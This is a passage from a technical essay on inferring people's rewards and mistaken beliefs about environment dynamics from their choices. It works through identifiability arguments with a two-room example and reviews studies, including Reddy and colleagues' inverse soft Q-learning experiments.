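Fix two different states s and t. The person believes there is a route s, s₁, s₂, … that never reaches t. Applying the first inequality along this route gives K(s,t) ≤ γⁿ K(sₙ,t) after n steps. K has finitely many entries and γⁿ shrinks to zero, so K(s,t) ≤ 0. All off-diagonal entries of K are therefore zero or negative. Since the person can also leave t and never return, some action leads from t to a state t_a with K(t_a,t) ≤ 0, and the second inequality gives K(t,t) ≤ 1. Each row of K sums to one and its off-diagonal entries are at most zero, so K(t,t) ≥ 1. Hence K(t,t) = 1, the other entries are 0, and M is the identity.

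In the two rooms, a person who thinks that button 1 always takes the cart to room 1 and button 2 always takes it to room 2 meets the condition. Under that belief, they can stay out of either room by always pressing the other room's button. One task in which the rooms differ in value then identifies the belief. A person who thinks that neither button does anything also has a deterministic belief, but under it they can't leave either room. Their choices depend only on the immediate rewards and are consistent with every table in which the two buttons have the same effect.

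The argument also works for uncertain beliefs, as long as the person is certain that they can avoid each state. Near-certainty is not enough when γ is high. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the person thinks that each button reaches its own room 99 percent of the time. They choose exactly like someone who thinks that the button for the room they are in always works and the other button fails 17 percent of the time.

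### Fewer unknowns, fewer tasks

The count of |S| − 1 tasks applies when the belief can be any transition table. On a seven-by-seven grid with four moves, that table has 49 × 48 × 4 = 9,408 free numbers. Even with one move as an anchor, the analyst needs 48 tasks, each with the exact frequency of every move in every cell. Reddy and colleagues, whose first simulated test uses a grid world, recommend more than one training task to rule out degenerate beliefs but do not say how many.

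People's beliefs about a grid are unlikely to be that strange. If the analyst assumes that the person expects each move to end in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, a row has at most four free numbers. With an anchor move, four tasks can then replace 48, provided that their value functions vary enough within every neighbourhood. If the analyst assumes deterministic beliefs, one task can be enough. The anchor gives the value of every cell, and each remaining equation gives the value of the cell where the person thinks a move leads. If no two cells have the same value, the analyst can identify that cell from its value.

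Reddy and colleagues use another restriction, which they call the action intent prior. They assume that the person mistakes one real action for another, so the believed result of pressing a is a mixture of what the available actions really do:

P_a(s'|s) = Σ_b f(b|s,a) P_b^real(s'|s),

where f(b|s,a) is the probability that the person who presses a in state s means b. On the grid, this leaves three free numbers per row, so three tasks and an anchor can do. If the person also makes the same mix-up in every cell, the four moves have only twelve unknown numbers between them, and one task supplies 147 frequencies. The restriction has no effect in the two rooms when each real button always reaches its own room, because a mixture of the two buttons can then produce any distribution over the rooms.

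Having few parameters does not guarantee identification. If the analyst assumes that each button does the same thing from either room, there are two unknowns, and one task supplies two frequencies. But adding the same amount to both buttons' chances of reaching room 1 does not change the person's choices, so the analyst learns only the difference between those chances. Assuming that both buttons are equally reliable as well would determine both values. The second person's choices, with an effect of 0.625, would then imply a belief that each button reaches its own room with probability 0.8125. That is close to this person's actual beliefs of 0.8 and 0.825, but the same estimate would be far from the beliefs of someone who holds 0.625 and 1.

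### Near-duplicate tasks and finite data

The results so far assume exact choice frequencies, but a real record has a finite number of presses, so its frequencies are estimates. The recipe for the anchor action inverts a matrix made of the value functions and the constant function. When two tasks have nearly the same value function, this matrix is nearly singular, and small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the belief. For example, two goals in neighbouring cells of a grid are almost the same goal to a person on the far side, so the analyst has to tell them apart from a small difference between the two sets of choices. If this difference is a tenth of the size of the choice effects, the analyst needs about a hundred times as many observations to measure it with the same relative accuracy.

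Economists have run into the same problem. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, derive formulas that compute beliefs directly from choice frequencies, but advise against using them for estimation because the results are unstable when the matrices are nearly singular. They instead use maximum likelihood, which looks for the rewards and beliefs that make the observed choices most probable. This makes better use of the data, but it can't supply information missing from the tasks.

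The size of the reward also affects how precisely the analyst can estimate the belief. Take the first person in the two rooms, and suppose the analyst has seen 1,000 presses in each room and knows the difference in value between the rooms exactly. With a reward of 1 per step, the standard error of the believed effect of the buttons is about 0.05, against a true value of 0.4. With a reward of 0.1, it is about 0.45, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the effect. With a reward of 20, the person would press button 2 about once in 77,000 presses, and the analyst would probably never see it. The informative tasks are those where the person cares about the outcome but still sometimes presses the button they think is worse.

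The reward must also be known in units of the choice noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) also fixes the choice noise at one unit, which is just a convention when the reward is unknown but becomes an assumption when it is known. If the first person's choices were twice as noisy as assumed, the analyst who uses button 2 as the anchor would infer an effect of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Adding tasks that reward being in a room would not reveal the error, because the log-odds in this example are always proportional to the reward.

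The analyst can measure the noise with the bonus for pressing button 1, even though that bonus is useless for learning the belief. The bonus makes the rooms equally valuable, so the log-odds of pressing button 1 equal the bonus divided by the noise, whatever the person believes about the buttons. After measuring the noise in one such task, the analyst can put the other rewards into the right units.

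### Rewards for reaching an outcome by a particular action

All this holds for rewards r(s,a), which the analyst can write down without knowing which state the person expects to reach. Reddy and colleagues allow a more general reward R(s,a,s') that also depends on the next state s', so the reward the person expects depends on their belief about the dynamics.

This does not always help. Suppose the reward has two separate parts, r(s,a) for the action and g(s') for the state reached, as when someone earns a point for arriving at a target. Put U = γV + g. The equation for soft-optimal choice becomes

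(I − γP_a) U_i = γ(r_i,a − log π_i,a) + g_i.

The right side is again known and the left side has the same form as before, so the same matrices M leave every choice unchanged. Tasks in which the person must reach a target, the kind of goal Reddy and colleagues mention for navigation, therefore do not remove the ambiguity.

Rewards that depend jointly on the action and its outcome can distinguish the two beliefs. Suppose each person earns 1 whenever pressing button 1 brings the cart to room 1, and nothing otherwise, even if button 2 brings it there. This works like a bet on what button 1 does. The first person in the two rooms, who thinks button 1 works better from room 1, now presses it 74 percent of the time in room 1 and 66 percent in room 2. The second person, who thinks the cart's position doesn't matter, presses it 69 percent of the time in both.

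This bet and one ordinary task together determine all four of the first person's believed probabilities. The ordinary task narrows the belief to the family that M generates, in which d is the same for both buttons. In the bet, the log-odds of button 1 are 1.058 in room 1 and 0.658 in room 2. Their difference equals d, so d is 0.4. This determines the effect of the buttons, and the log-odds in either room then determine the level of the probabilities.

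Counting equations gives a lower bound on the number of tasks the analyst needs. Without an anchor, the belief has |S|(|S| − 1)|A| unknowns, and each task supplies |S|(|A| − 1) equations beyond those needed for its own value function. The analyst therefore needs at least (|S| − 1)|A|/(|A| − 1) tasks, which is 2 in the two rooms and 64 on the seven-by-seven grid. That many may not be enough, because a badly chosen set of tasks could still be uninformative.

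### Time periods in place of tasks

The closest results come from econometrics, where An and colleagues study people who choose repeatedly over a limited span of life, such as the years until retirement. They call the believed dynamics "subjective expectations". The person has one reward function and one belief throughout, and the value of each state changes only because the end comes closer. Each period therefore serves as a task. The rewards are unknown but the same in every period, so subtracting the equations for consecutive periods removes them.

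The number of periods depends on what the analyst knows in advance. Here J is the number of states:

| Beliefs known in advance | Final period unobserved | Final period observed |
|---|---|---|
| One action in one state | 2J periods | 2J − 2 periods |
| One action in every state | J + 1 periods | J − 1 periods |

The results also require the choices to vary enough over time, which the analyst can check in the data. Every case except the lower right one further requires some action whose believed consequences differ enough from those of the reference action.

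The lower right entry resembles the case with known rewards and an anchor action. In the final period there is no future to consider, so the analyst can infer the rewards from the choices regardless of beliefs, but can learn nothing about beliefs from them. The equations require J − 1 periods before the final one, or J in total, which is one more than stated in the paper. The number of informative periods matches the |S| − 1 tasks found above.

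The first row is more surprising, because knowing the belief about one action in a single state gives much less information than having an anchor action. It is enough in a limited horizon because each period's value function depends on the next period's, and the two functions differ. A matrix M has to transform both consistently, and with enough periods the only remaining possibility is a uniform shift, in which every action in every state becomes more likely to lead to some state by the same amount. Knowing the belief about one action in one state determines that shift. In a stationary task, the same value function appears on both sides of the equation, so M has much more freedom.

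When a person's decision problem has no end date, their choices don't change over time, so An and colleagues need a different source of variation. They assume a second state variable, such as a feature of the wider economy, that enters the reward linearly and whose dynamics the person knows correctly. Taking differences of differences across its values removes the unknown rewards. These values serve as the tasks, and there must be at least two more of them than there are states of the first variable. The person's beliefs about one action must also be known in full.

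To support partial knowledge of this kind, An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's expectations of their own survival matched actuarial statistics at age 68 but differed substantially at other ages. In simulations with three states, assuming correct beliefs when the simulated people had false ones shifted the estimated rewards by 27, 40 and 22 percent. These errors did not shrink as the sample grew from 300 to 2,500 people. Estimating the beliefs along with the rewards avoided these errors, although the belief estimates were less accurate than the reward estimates.

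They also apply the method to American women between 39 and 60 deciding whether to work, and divide household income into three groups. The estimates suggest that people with low incomes are too optimistic about their income rising. With correct beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would work more, and those with high incomes would work less. The method needs six years of choices from each woman and assumes that she learns nothing about how incomes change during or after that time. This is a strong assumption, because people see their own income every year.

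### One task and many restrictions: tennis serves

As an example of a known reward, Rawat and Rust mention the tennis study *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024). It has a single task, in which the server wants to win the service game. There are 324 states, each defined by the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of the two previous first serves. In each state, the server aims left, right or at the receiver's body. The beliefs are, for each direction, the chance that the serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally.

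One task cannot identify an unrestricted belief over 324 states. Anderson and colleagues calculate that describing the serves and their outcomes without restrictions would take 4,536 parameters per pair of players. They instead use 32 parameters for the beliefs and one for the amount of choice noise. The rules of tennis also narrow the possible beliefs, since a first serve has only three possible results.

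The same 32 parameters have to account for both the choices of direction and the outcomes of the points, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between what the server seems to expect and what really happens. This makes the estimates more stable but probably also pulls them towards the truth, so a server's real misconceptions could be larger than estimated.

The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues compare servers who plan the whole game, servers who only try to win the current point, and servers who consider one serve at a time. If servers are assumed to plan the whole game, the fitted beliefs are too pessimistic, implying that Andy Murray wins 58 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, when he won 72 percent. The model in which he only tries to win the current point gives 72 percent. Among the ten pairs of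 elite players studied most closely, the whole-game model is best by the usual model-comparison criterion for one pair, the current-point model for four, the single-serve model for three, and a purely statistical description for two.

The pessimism comes from the noise estimate. The fitted noise is close to zero, so a server who varies the direction must believe that all directions are almost equally good, and the fitting procedure adjusts the estimated beliefs until they imply this. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' mistakes come mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and only slightly from poor planning. The mistakes seem to matter a lot. If Rafael Nadal used the best serve directions against Djokovic, and Djokovic did not adapt, Nadal's chance of winning a service game would rise from 71 to 91.5 percent.

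## Recovering the unknown rewards once the belief is shared

Suppose the person has finished |S| − 1 sufficiently different tasks with known rewards and now starts a *target task*, whose reward the analyst does not know. The earlier tasks have narrowed the belief to a family of tables, one for each admissible matrix M, which all predict the same choices. The analyst takes any table P_a from this family and looks for the rewards that explain the new policy π. They are

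r_a = log π_a + (I − γP_a)V, one reward for each function V on the states,

where r_a and log π_a are the columns for action a.

### The leftover ambiguity in the belief is harmless

Any other table in the family satisfies I − γP'_a = (I − γP_a)M⁻¹, so its rewards are log π_a + (I − γP_a)M⁻¹V'. Because M is invertible, M⁻¹V' can be any function on the states, just as V' can, so the analyst gets the same set of rewards even from the wrong table. The analyst needs an anchor action to identify the person's belief, but can recover this set of rewards without one.

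The same holds after the analyst narrows the set with an assumption about the reward, such as "the person does not care which button they press". It does not hold for assumptions about the value function. Of the two people in the previous section, the first thinks that the cart tends to stay where it is, and the second thinks that its position makes no difference. Both press button 1 about 64 percent of the time when room 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. If the first person correctly tells the analyst that being in room 1 is worth 1.5625 more to them than being in room 2, and the analyst combines this with the second person's table, the analyst will conclude that the first person dislikes pressing button 1, by 0.32 per press, when in fact they don't care which button they press.

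M also matters when the analyst wants to know what the person expected to happen. In room 1, one of the two people expects button 2 to leave the cart there 50 percent of the time, and the other expects 17.5 percent. The analyst cannot tell from their choices which of them the outcome will surprise.

It matters again when someone corrects part of the belief. If a colleague explains both buttons fully, the analyst can predict the person's new behaviour from the reward and the real table, without M. Both people would then press button 1 about 71 percent of the time. But if the colleague explains only that button 1 always leads to room 1, each person keeps their old belief about button 2. The person who thinks the cart tends to stay then presses button 1 about 62 percent of the time in room 1 and 71 percent in room 2, while the other presses it 68 percent of the time in both.

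### The potential that remains

The reward recovered for the target task can still include potential shaping under the believed dynamics, which can mislead a helper who plans with the real dynamics. In the two rooms, we can calculate how large the potential must be to mislead the helper.

Button 1 really always leads to room 1 and button 2 to room 2. The person thinks that the cart tends to stay and wants it in room 1, for a reward of 1 per step. Give room 1 a potential of φ and room 2 a potential of 0. The helper's log-odds of pressing button 1 are then 0.9 + 0.216φ in either room, so the helper presses the wrong button more often than the right one once φ falls below about −4.2. With φ = −5, the reward is:

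| Reward | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In room 1 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| In room 2 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

Under this reward, the person would still press button 1 about 64 percent of the time, because they would hope to collect the 2.25 repeatedly and think that button 1 often fails when the cart is in room 2. The helper knows that button 1 never fails. It keeps the cart in room 2 because staying there earns 0.45 per step, compared with 0.05 for staying in room 1.

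The only objection to this reward is that it is an odd thing to want. An analyst might reasonably discount it for that reason, but doing so requires an assumption about what people want.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One such assumption is that the person cares about where they are and not about what they do to get there. As with the two buttons earlier, the reward then cancels when the analyst subtracts the equations for two actions a and b:

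log π_a − log π_b = γ(P_a − P_b)V.

The left side is known, so we can solve the equation for V. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only ones that every difference P_a − P_b sends to zero. Equivalently, stacking P_a − P_b for a fixed b and every other action a must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. They state this for a person who knows the environment, but the algebra uses only the table the person plans with. The choice of table within the family doesn't affect this condition either, because P'_a − P'_b = (P_a − P_b)M⁻¹, which leaves the rank unchanged.

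In the two rooms, the person who thinks the cart tends to stay believes that button 1 raises the chance of room 1 by 0.4. With log-odds of 0.5625, the difference in value is therefore 0.5625/(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.5625. Substituting this into the equation for either button gives the correct reward difference of 1. With the other person's table, the difference in value is 1 and the reward difference is again 1.

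The condition depends on what the person thinks their actions can change. Someone who thinks that neither button does anything has P_1 = P_2, so the rank is zero. Their choices then give no information about which room they prefer, even if the real buttons work.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Suppose a worker believes that day and night shifts always alternate, whatever they do. If γ is 0.9, raising the reward of every day state by 0.9 and lowering that of every night state by 1 leaves their choices unchanged. If the worker could in fact have asked for two day shifts in a row, a helper would need to know how much they prefer days, but could not learn this from their recorded choices.

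For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues turn the rank condition into one that an analyst can check on a diagram. Two states are linked if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The worker's day states never link to night states, because the worker can never choose between them at a single moment.

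The equation also tests the assumption. On a seven-by-seven grid with four moves, it gives 147 conditions on 48 unknown differences in value, so it has no solution for most policies. If there is no solution, the person cares about their moves or planned this task with a different belief. Cao and colleagues suggest then taking the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the inferred reward depend on the action as little as possible.

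Small violations of the assumption can noticeably distort the inferred rewards. If pressing button 1 carries an effort penalty of 0.1, the person's log-odds fall from 0.5625 to 0.4625. An analyst who ignores the effort infers a reward difference of 0.82 between the rooms instead of 1. The error grows as the believed effect of the buttons shrinks, because the analyst divides the log-odds by that effect.

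### A known payoff for one action

The analyst may instead know the payoff g of one action b in every state. For a given table, this fixes the value function at V = (I − γP_b)⁻¹(g − log π_b), and with it the rewards of all other actions. This leaves no free constant and requires no rank condition. The result is again the same for every table in the family. Unlike an anchor action, b needs only a known payoff, and the person may be badly wrong about where it leads, since the shared belief accounts for that.

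If g is wrong, the error e becomes a potential of (I − γP_b)⁻¹e, which can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as e. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the reward, so only errors that vary between states matter. Suppose the analyst assumes that button 2 gives no reward in either room, when in fact every button gives a reward of 1 in room 1. The inferred reward is then 0.5625 for pressing button 1 in either room and 0 otherwise. A helper who plans with this reward happens to press the right button as the controls are currently wired. If the controls were rewired so that button 1 led to room 2, the helper would keep pressing it.

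### The mirror solution

Now suppose that the analyst does not know the reward in any task and only assumes that rewards depend on the state. By the equation above, behaviour depends on the belief and the values only through the product (P_1 − P_2)V_i. Swapping the believed effects of the two buttons reverses the sign of P_1 − P_2, and replacing every V_i by −V_i reverses it back. The new reward for task i is

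r'_i(s) = log π_i(1|s) + log π_i(2|s) − r_i(s).

We can check this by substituting −V_i and the swapped tables into the formula for the reward. For button 1, this gives log π_i(1|s) − V_i(s) + γ(P_2V_i)(s). The original equation for button 2 gives V_i(s) − γ(P_2V_i)(s) = r_i(s) − log π_i(2|s), so the new reward is log π_i(1|s) + log π_i(2|s) − r_i(s). The new equation for button 2 gives the same result, so the new reward also depends only on the state.

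For the person who thinks the cart tends to stay and earns 1 per step in room 1, the mirror reward is −2.46 in room 1 and −1.46 in room 2. These rewards describe someone who has the buttons the wrong way round and prefers room 2 by 1. If the person presses the buttons with different frequencies in the two rooms, the logarithms differ between the rooms and the reward is no longer exactly reversed, but the preferred room is still always reversed. The swap is the same in every task, so the mirror solution fits a hundred tasks as well as it fits one.

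Larger worlds have mirror solutions too. With two actions, the swap works for any number of states. On a grid with four moves, suppose one person believes that every move reliably reaches the intended neighbouring cell. A second person believes that each move leads to one of the other three neighbours with equal probability, and has values that are reversed and three times as large. The two behave identically away from the edges, and a similar adjustment works at the edges. The second belief is strange, but assuming that moves end in neighbouring cells does not rule it out.

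In the two-room example, the analyst can rule out the mirror solution by knowing which room the person wanted in one task, even without knowing how much they wanted it. The room with the higher reward also has the higher value, because the expected discounted future value can differ between the rooms by at most γ times their difference in value. The person's choices in that task therefore determine which room they wanted in every other task.

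The analyst still can't tell whether the person cares a lot or thinks the buttons are strong. If the person presses each button equally often in both rooms, the analyst can at least compare tasks, and might find that the person wanted room 2 in one task twice as much as room 1 in another. If the analyst knows the full reward in one task, they can narrow the belief to the harmless family and recover every other state-only reward up to a constant.

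With more than two rooms, knowing one direction is not enough. The person might have two rooms swapped, both in where they think the buttons lead and in how much they value being in each room. If the known direction does not involve those rooms, this explanation also fits their behavior in every task. The |S| − 1 known rewards from the previous section rule out all such swaps.

An analyst who is unsure of the direction might still know that the person is not doing too badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) formalise this knowledge in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. In their setting, several imperfect demonstrators share one reward, and the environment's dynamics are known. The analyst sets an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their bound.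 Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

In the two-room example, someone who presses button 1 in 64 percent of steps keeps the cart in room 1 about 64 percent of the time. If they want room 1, they fall short of the best possible by 36 percentage points, and if they want room 2, by 64. An analyst who can justify assuming a shortfall below 50 points can therefore rule out room 2 without modelling the person's belief about the buttons. This works only if the person does not have the buttons mixed up. When tasks have different rewards, evidence from one task also doesn't narrow the possible rewards in another, so each task needs its own bound.

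### Tasks that share a few patterns

The methods above infer each target reward separately once they have the belief. If the record for a task is short, it may include few of the choices that the formulas need, and some states may not appear at all. Pooling the tasks can fill these gaps if their rewards or policies are similar.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for many agents with different rewards in one environment. For each agent, state and action, they take the log-odds of the action against a reference action and arrange them in a matrix with one row per agent. They assume this matrix has low rank k, so each agent's log-odds are a weighted sum of k shared patterns, with weights that differ between agents.

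The method first fits the patterns and weights to the observed choices. It then converts each pattern into a reward and uses each agent's weights to combine these rewards. The conversion needs an assumption that fixes the potential. Tran and colleagues assume that, in every state, a known weighted average of the rewards over actions has a known value. Knowing the reward for one action in every state is a special case. The conversion takes the most computation, and the method performs it once for each of the k patterns instead of once per agent.

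Their theorem bounds the error in the log-odds, and through it the loss from planning with the inferred rewards under new dynamics. For large samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of k/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the total number of observed choices. The theorem requires log-odds of limited size, known dynamics and enough coverage. An agent need not visit every state if others do, but the agents who visit a state must differ enough in their weights to reveal all k patterns there. If k is larger than one, even many visits by agents with the same weights are not enough.

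To test the coverage condition, the researchers deleted observations from the agents who contributed most to one pattern at selected states, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of observations without regard to pattern. The extra error appeared mainly in the targeted pattern and grew with the number of deletions.

They ran three simulations: a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, a highway with traffic, and a recommender system whose users tire of topics. The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards, in states that the agent itself had not visited but others had, for 128 agents:

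| Simulation | Choices per agent | Low-rank method | Each agent fitted separately | Agents sorted into four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Pooling helps most when each agent supplies little data. Adding agents did not improve the low-rank method, whose correlations were about the same with 8 agents as with 128. In the recommender simulation, the researchers also changed the dynamics so that users rarely saw their favourite topic. The low-rank method kept its performance as users moved into states they had not visited before, while two methods that fit each user separately lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable return for every 10-percentage-point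 increase in time spent in such states. The researchers did not run this test in the other two simulations, where plausible changes to the dynamics did not push agents far enough into unfamiliar states.

The experiments use a faster approximation to the estimator in the theorem. In twelve comparisons, the exact version did better in five, the approximation did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. All the data are synthetic. Before computing the correlations, the researchers convert the true rewards to the form their method assumes, in which the rewards average zero over the actions in every state. In that form, a person who cares only about being in room 1 and presses button 1 equally often in both rooms appears to care only about which button they press.

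For a person with false beliefs, the larger problem is that Tran and colleagues assume every agent plans with the real dynamics. The first step of their method still works when the belief is false, because it describes only behaviour, but the conversion into rewards does not. Suppose the analyst knows that button 2 gives a reward of 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, and the person thinks the cart tends to stay. Under the real table, someone who cared only about rooms would press button 1 about 71 percent of the time. The person presses it 64 percent of the time, so the analyst infers a dislike of button 1 equal to a reward of -0.34 per press. Replacing the real table with one from the shared family would remove this error, but the low-rank assumption cannot identify that table, because it restricts the policies and any belief fits any set of policies.

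### Few changes or few features

Restricting the rewards themselves could help more. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies one agent whose reward changes over a limited number of steps, again with known dynamics. Each step has its own reward, so the steps correspond to tasks.

They first assume that the reward changes rarely and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It extends the current stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, then begins a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

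Alternatively, they assume that every reward is a weighted sum of a few unknown features, so the matrix of rewards over time has low rank. Minimising the rank exactly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

Both methods recover the truth in a five-by-five grid when they receive the exact policy. In one experiment, an agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell drifted over 50 steps, and the second method recovered the two features and their weights. The researchers then planned with the recovered rewards in a grid with added walls. The resulting policy explained the true agent's behaviour almost as well as a policy planned with the true reward, with log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.250 respectively. Two older methods scored −1.324 and −1.355.

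Recovering the rewards is much harder with finite data. When the reward truly changed five times, the first method needed 8 million trajectories to find all five changes every time. With 200,000, it found about one on average. It tends to find too few because an explanation with fewer changes can also fit noisy estimates of the policy.

Shehab and colleagues use these assumptions to choose among rewards under a known belief, but the assumptions might also help an analyst choose among beliefs. If every task's reward combines the same two features, each new task on the seven-by-seven grid adds two unknown weights and 147 choice frequencies, so the shortfall of observations shrinks as tasks accumulate. A wrong belief would then usually need more than two features to explain the same choices. This argument rests only on counting, and it fails when rewards are weak. Weak rewards make the person's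 choices nearly random, and the log-frequencies then depend almost linearly on the rewards, so log π_i plus a constant is a reward with about two features. That reward fits under any belief, so the analyst again learns almost nothing about what the person thinks the moves do.

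## Methods and experiments that use the assumption

Analysts who study real people have a limited number of recorded choices, often in an environment with too many states to list. The most direct method for this situation is *inverse soft Q-learning* (Reddy et al., 2018), which fits one model of the believed dynamics to a person's choices in several tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues tested it on simulated users and on 12 people playing a video game.

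### Inverse soft Q-learning

The method needs the reward for each training task and a record of the action the person took in each state they visited. It does not use where those actions led, because that would be evidence only about the real dynamics.

Each task has its own soft Q-function Q_i, and all tasks share one model of the believed dynamics, P_a. On a small grid, the Q-functions and the dynamics model are tables of numbers. In larger environments, Reddy and colleagues use a small neural network for each Q_i and a model with a few adjustable parameters for P_a.

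The Q-functions have to make the recorded choices probable. Under the soft-optimal choice rule, Q_i gives each action a probability π_i(a|s), so the analyst adds up −log π_i(a|s) over all recorded choices and tries to make the sum small. The Q-functions also have to fit a person who holds the belief P_a. The Bellman error measures how far they are from doing so:

δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ_s' P_a(s'|s) [R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s')].

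It is zero for every state and action exactly when Q_i is the soft Q-function of someone who believes P_a and pursues the reward R_i. Ideally, the analyst would accept only solutions with zero error. Reddy and colleagues approximate this by adding the squared errors to the cost, with a weight ρ:

cost = Σ_i Σ_(s,a) in record i −log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s,a δ_i(s,a)².

A standard gradient method then lowers the cost by adjusting the Q-functions and the dynamics model together.

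P_a appears only in the penalty, so the choices inform the belief only through the Q-functions. The choices determine the differences between the Q-values in each state but not their level, since adding the same number to every Q-value in a state does not change the choice probabilities. The penalty then selects a level and a belief that are consistent with the reward. Where several beliefs achieve zero error, as in the two rooms, which one the method returns depends on where the search starts.

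The weight ρ was 0.002 for both the grid and the video game, and 2 for a task with continuous movement. A low weight prioritizes explaining the choices over keeping the Q-functions fully consistent with the belief. One conference reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper called the penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. Another pointed out that it turns the Bellman equation from a constraint into a second objective.

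When states are continuous, the analyst cannot add up errors over all of them, so Reddy and colleagues compute errors only at states that a random player visits in the real environment. Averaging over next states would also require an integral, which they avoid by assuming that the person believes each action has a single definite outcome. The reviewer who criticised the penalty also objected to this assumption, because people seem to take uncertainty into account.

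### Extra tasks and the action intent prior

Reddy and colleagues want more than one training task to rule out the degenerate belief that every action leads straight to the target. A second task with a different target does this because the same table must also fit the person's different actions in that task.

Another remedy is the action intent prior, which assumes that the person mistakes one real action for another. It requires knowing the real dynamics, and it excludes some false beliefs. For example, a person who ignores inertia expects a movement that no available action can produce.

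### Scrambled moves on a grid

The first test uses a seven-by-seven grid with four moves that always work. The reward consists of a large bonus for reaching the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid, and a term that rewards getting closer. There are 49 tasks, one for each possible target cell. Reddy and colleagues simulated two users with false beliefs about the moves. One mixed up the four moves in the same way in every cell, so that "left" might really mean down, while the other's mix-ups could differ from cell to cell. Both planned almost optimally given their beliefs.

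The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations per training task, varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 49, and measured how accurately the learned belief predicted the next state that the user expected. They also used the belief to assist the user. When the user chooses a move, the assistant looks up where the user expects to end up and carries out the real move whose distribution of outcomes is closest to that expectation, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This method does not require knowing the user's reward.

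Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks. The mix-up that was the same in every cell was much easier to learn than the one that varied between cells. The action intent prior improved accuracy for the consistent mix-up, but its effect on the varying one was inconsistent.

The users in this test suit the method well. The effect a user expects from an action is always the real effect of a different action, so the action intent prior contains the user's actual belief. The beliefs are also deterministic, and under them the user can avoid any cell forever, so the beliefs can be identified from enough tasks even without an anchor action.

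The assistant is less reliable when people are uncertain about what their actions do. Suppose each real button in the two-room example works 95 percent of the time, and a person in room 1 presses button 2. If they think position makes no difference, they expect to stay in room 1 with probability 0.175, and the assistant presses button 2. If they think the cart tends to stay, they expect to stay with probability 0.5. This is equally far from the effects of both real buttons, so the assistant has no basis for choosing. The two people make the same choices in every task with a known reward r(s,a), so the leftover ambiguity M matters for this kind of assistance even though it is harmless for inferring rewards.

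A reviewer also asked how the researchers collected the demonstrations, since a real user who saw the results of their moves would soon notice the mix-up. The simulated users don't notice it because their beliefs never change.

### A user who ignores inertia

The second test has a continuous state. A simulated user steers a point mass with four arrow keys, from rest at a random position to a target within a unit square. Each key press accelerates the mass, and the mass keeps its speed, but the user thinks that a key press sets the velocity directly and that the mass has no inertia. This error was inspired by the psychological study of projectiles mentioned at the start. When the user plays alone, the mass swings back and forth around the target or leaves the square.

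Reddy and colleagues used 49 training tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. They checked the Bellman error at states from 500 runs of a random player. They modeled the belief as a linear equation with eight unknown coefficients between 0 and 1. The method recovered the user's false belief, with coefficients of 0 for inertia and 1 for direct control of velocity. With assistance based on this model, the user tended to move straight to the target.

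The researchers chose the right family of equations in advance, so the method only had to find eight numbers. They call this a limitation because the dynamics models in their continuous tasks were all small, and larger ones would need better ways to rule out false solutions.

### Learning rewards from the wrong moves

The third experiment comes closest to the purpose of the shared-belief assumption. Reddy and colleagues reused the grid and the user whose moves were mixed up in the same way everywhere. They first learned the user's belief from tasks with known rewards, then used it in standard inverse reinforcement learning to infer an unknown reward, represented as a table with one number per cell. To evaluate the inferred reward, they trained a policy on it and measured how much of the true reward the policy collected.

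The experiment compared learning the belief first with two alternatives, on ten tasks with ten random seeds each. Standard inverse reinforcement learning under the real dynamics failed to learn the reward. A method that learned the reward and the belief at the same time did better than random but much worse than learning the belief first.

Reddy and colleagues connect the poor result of joint learning to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. The mirror solutions from the previous section may explain it better, because the planner here is soft-optimal and only its belief is unknown. The mirror solutions may also help explain why they found the correct belief too difficult to learn when the training rewards were unknown.

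A reviewer asked what happens if the belief is only slightly wrong, which this experiment does not test.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

All the users so far were simulated, so they met the assumptions by construction. The study with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags with a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The reward includes a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

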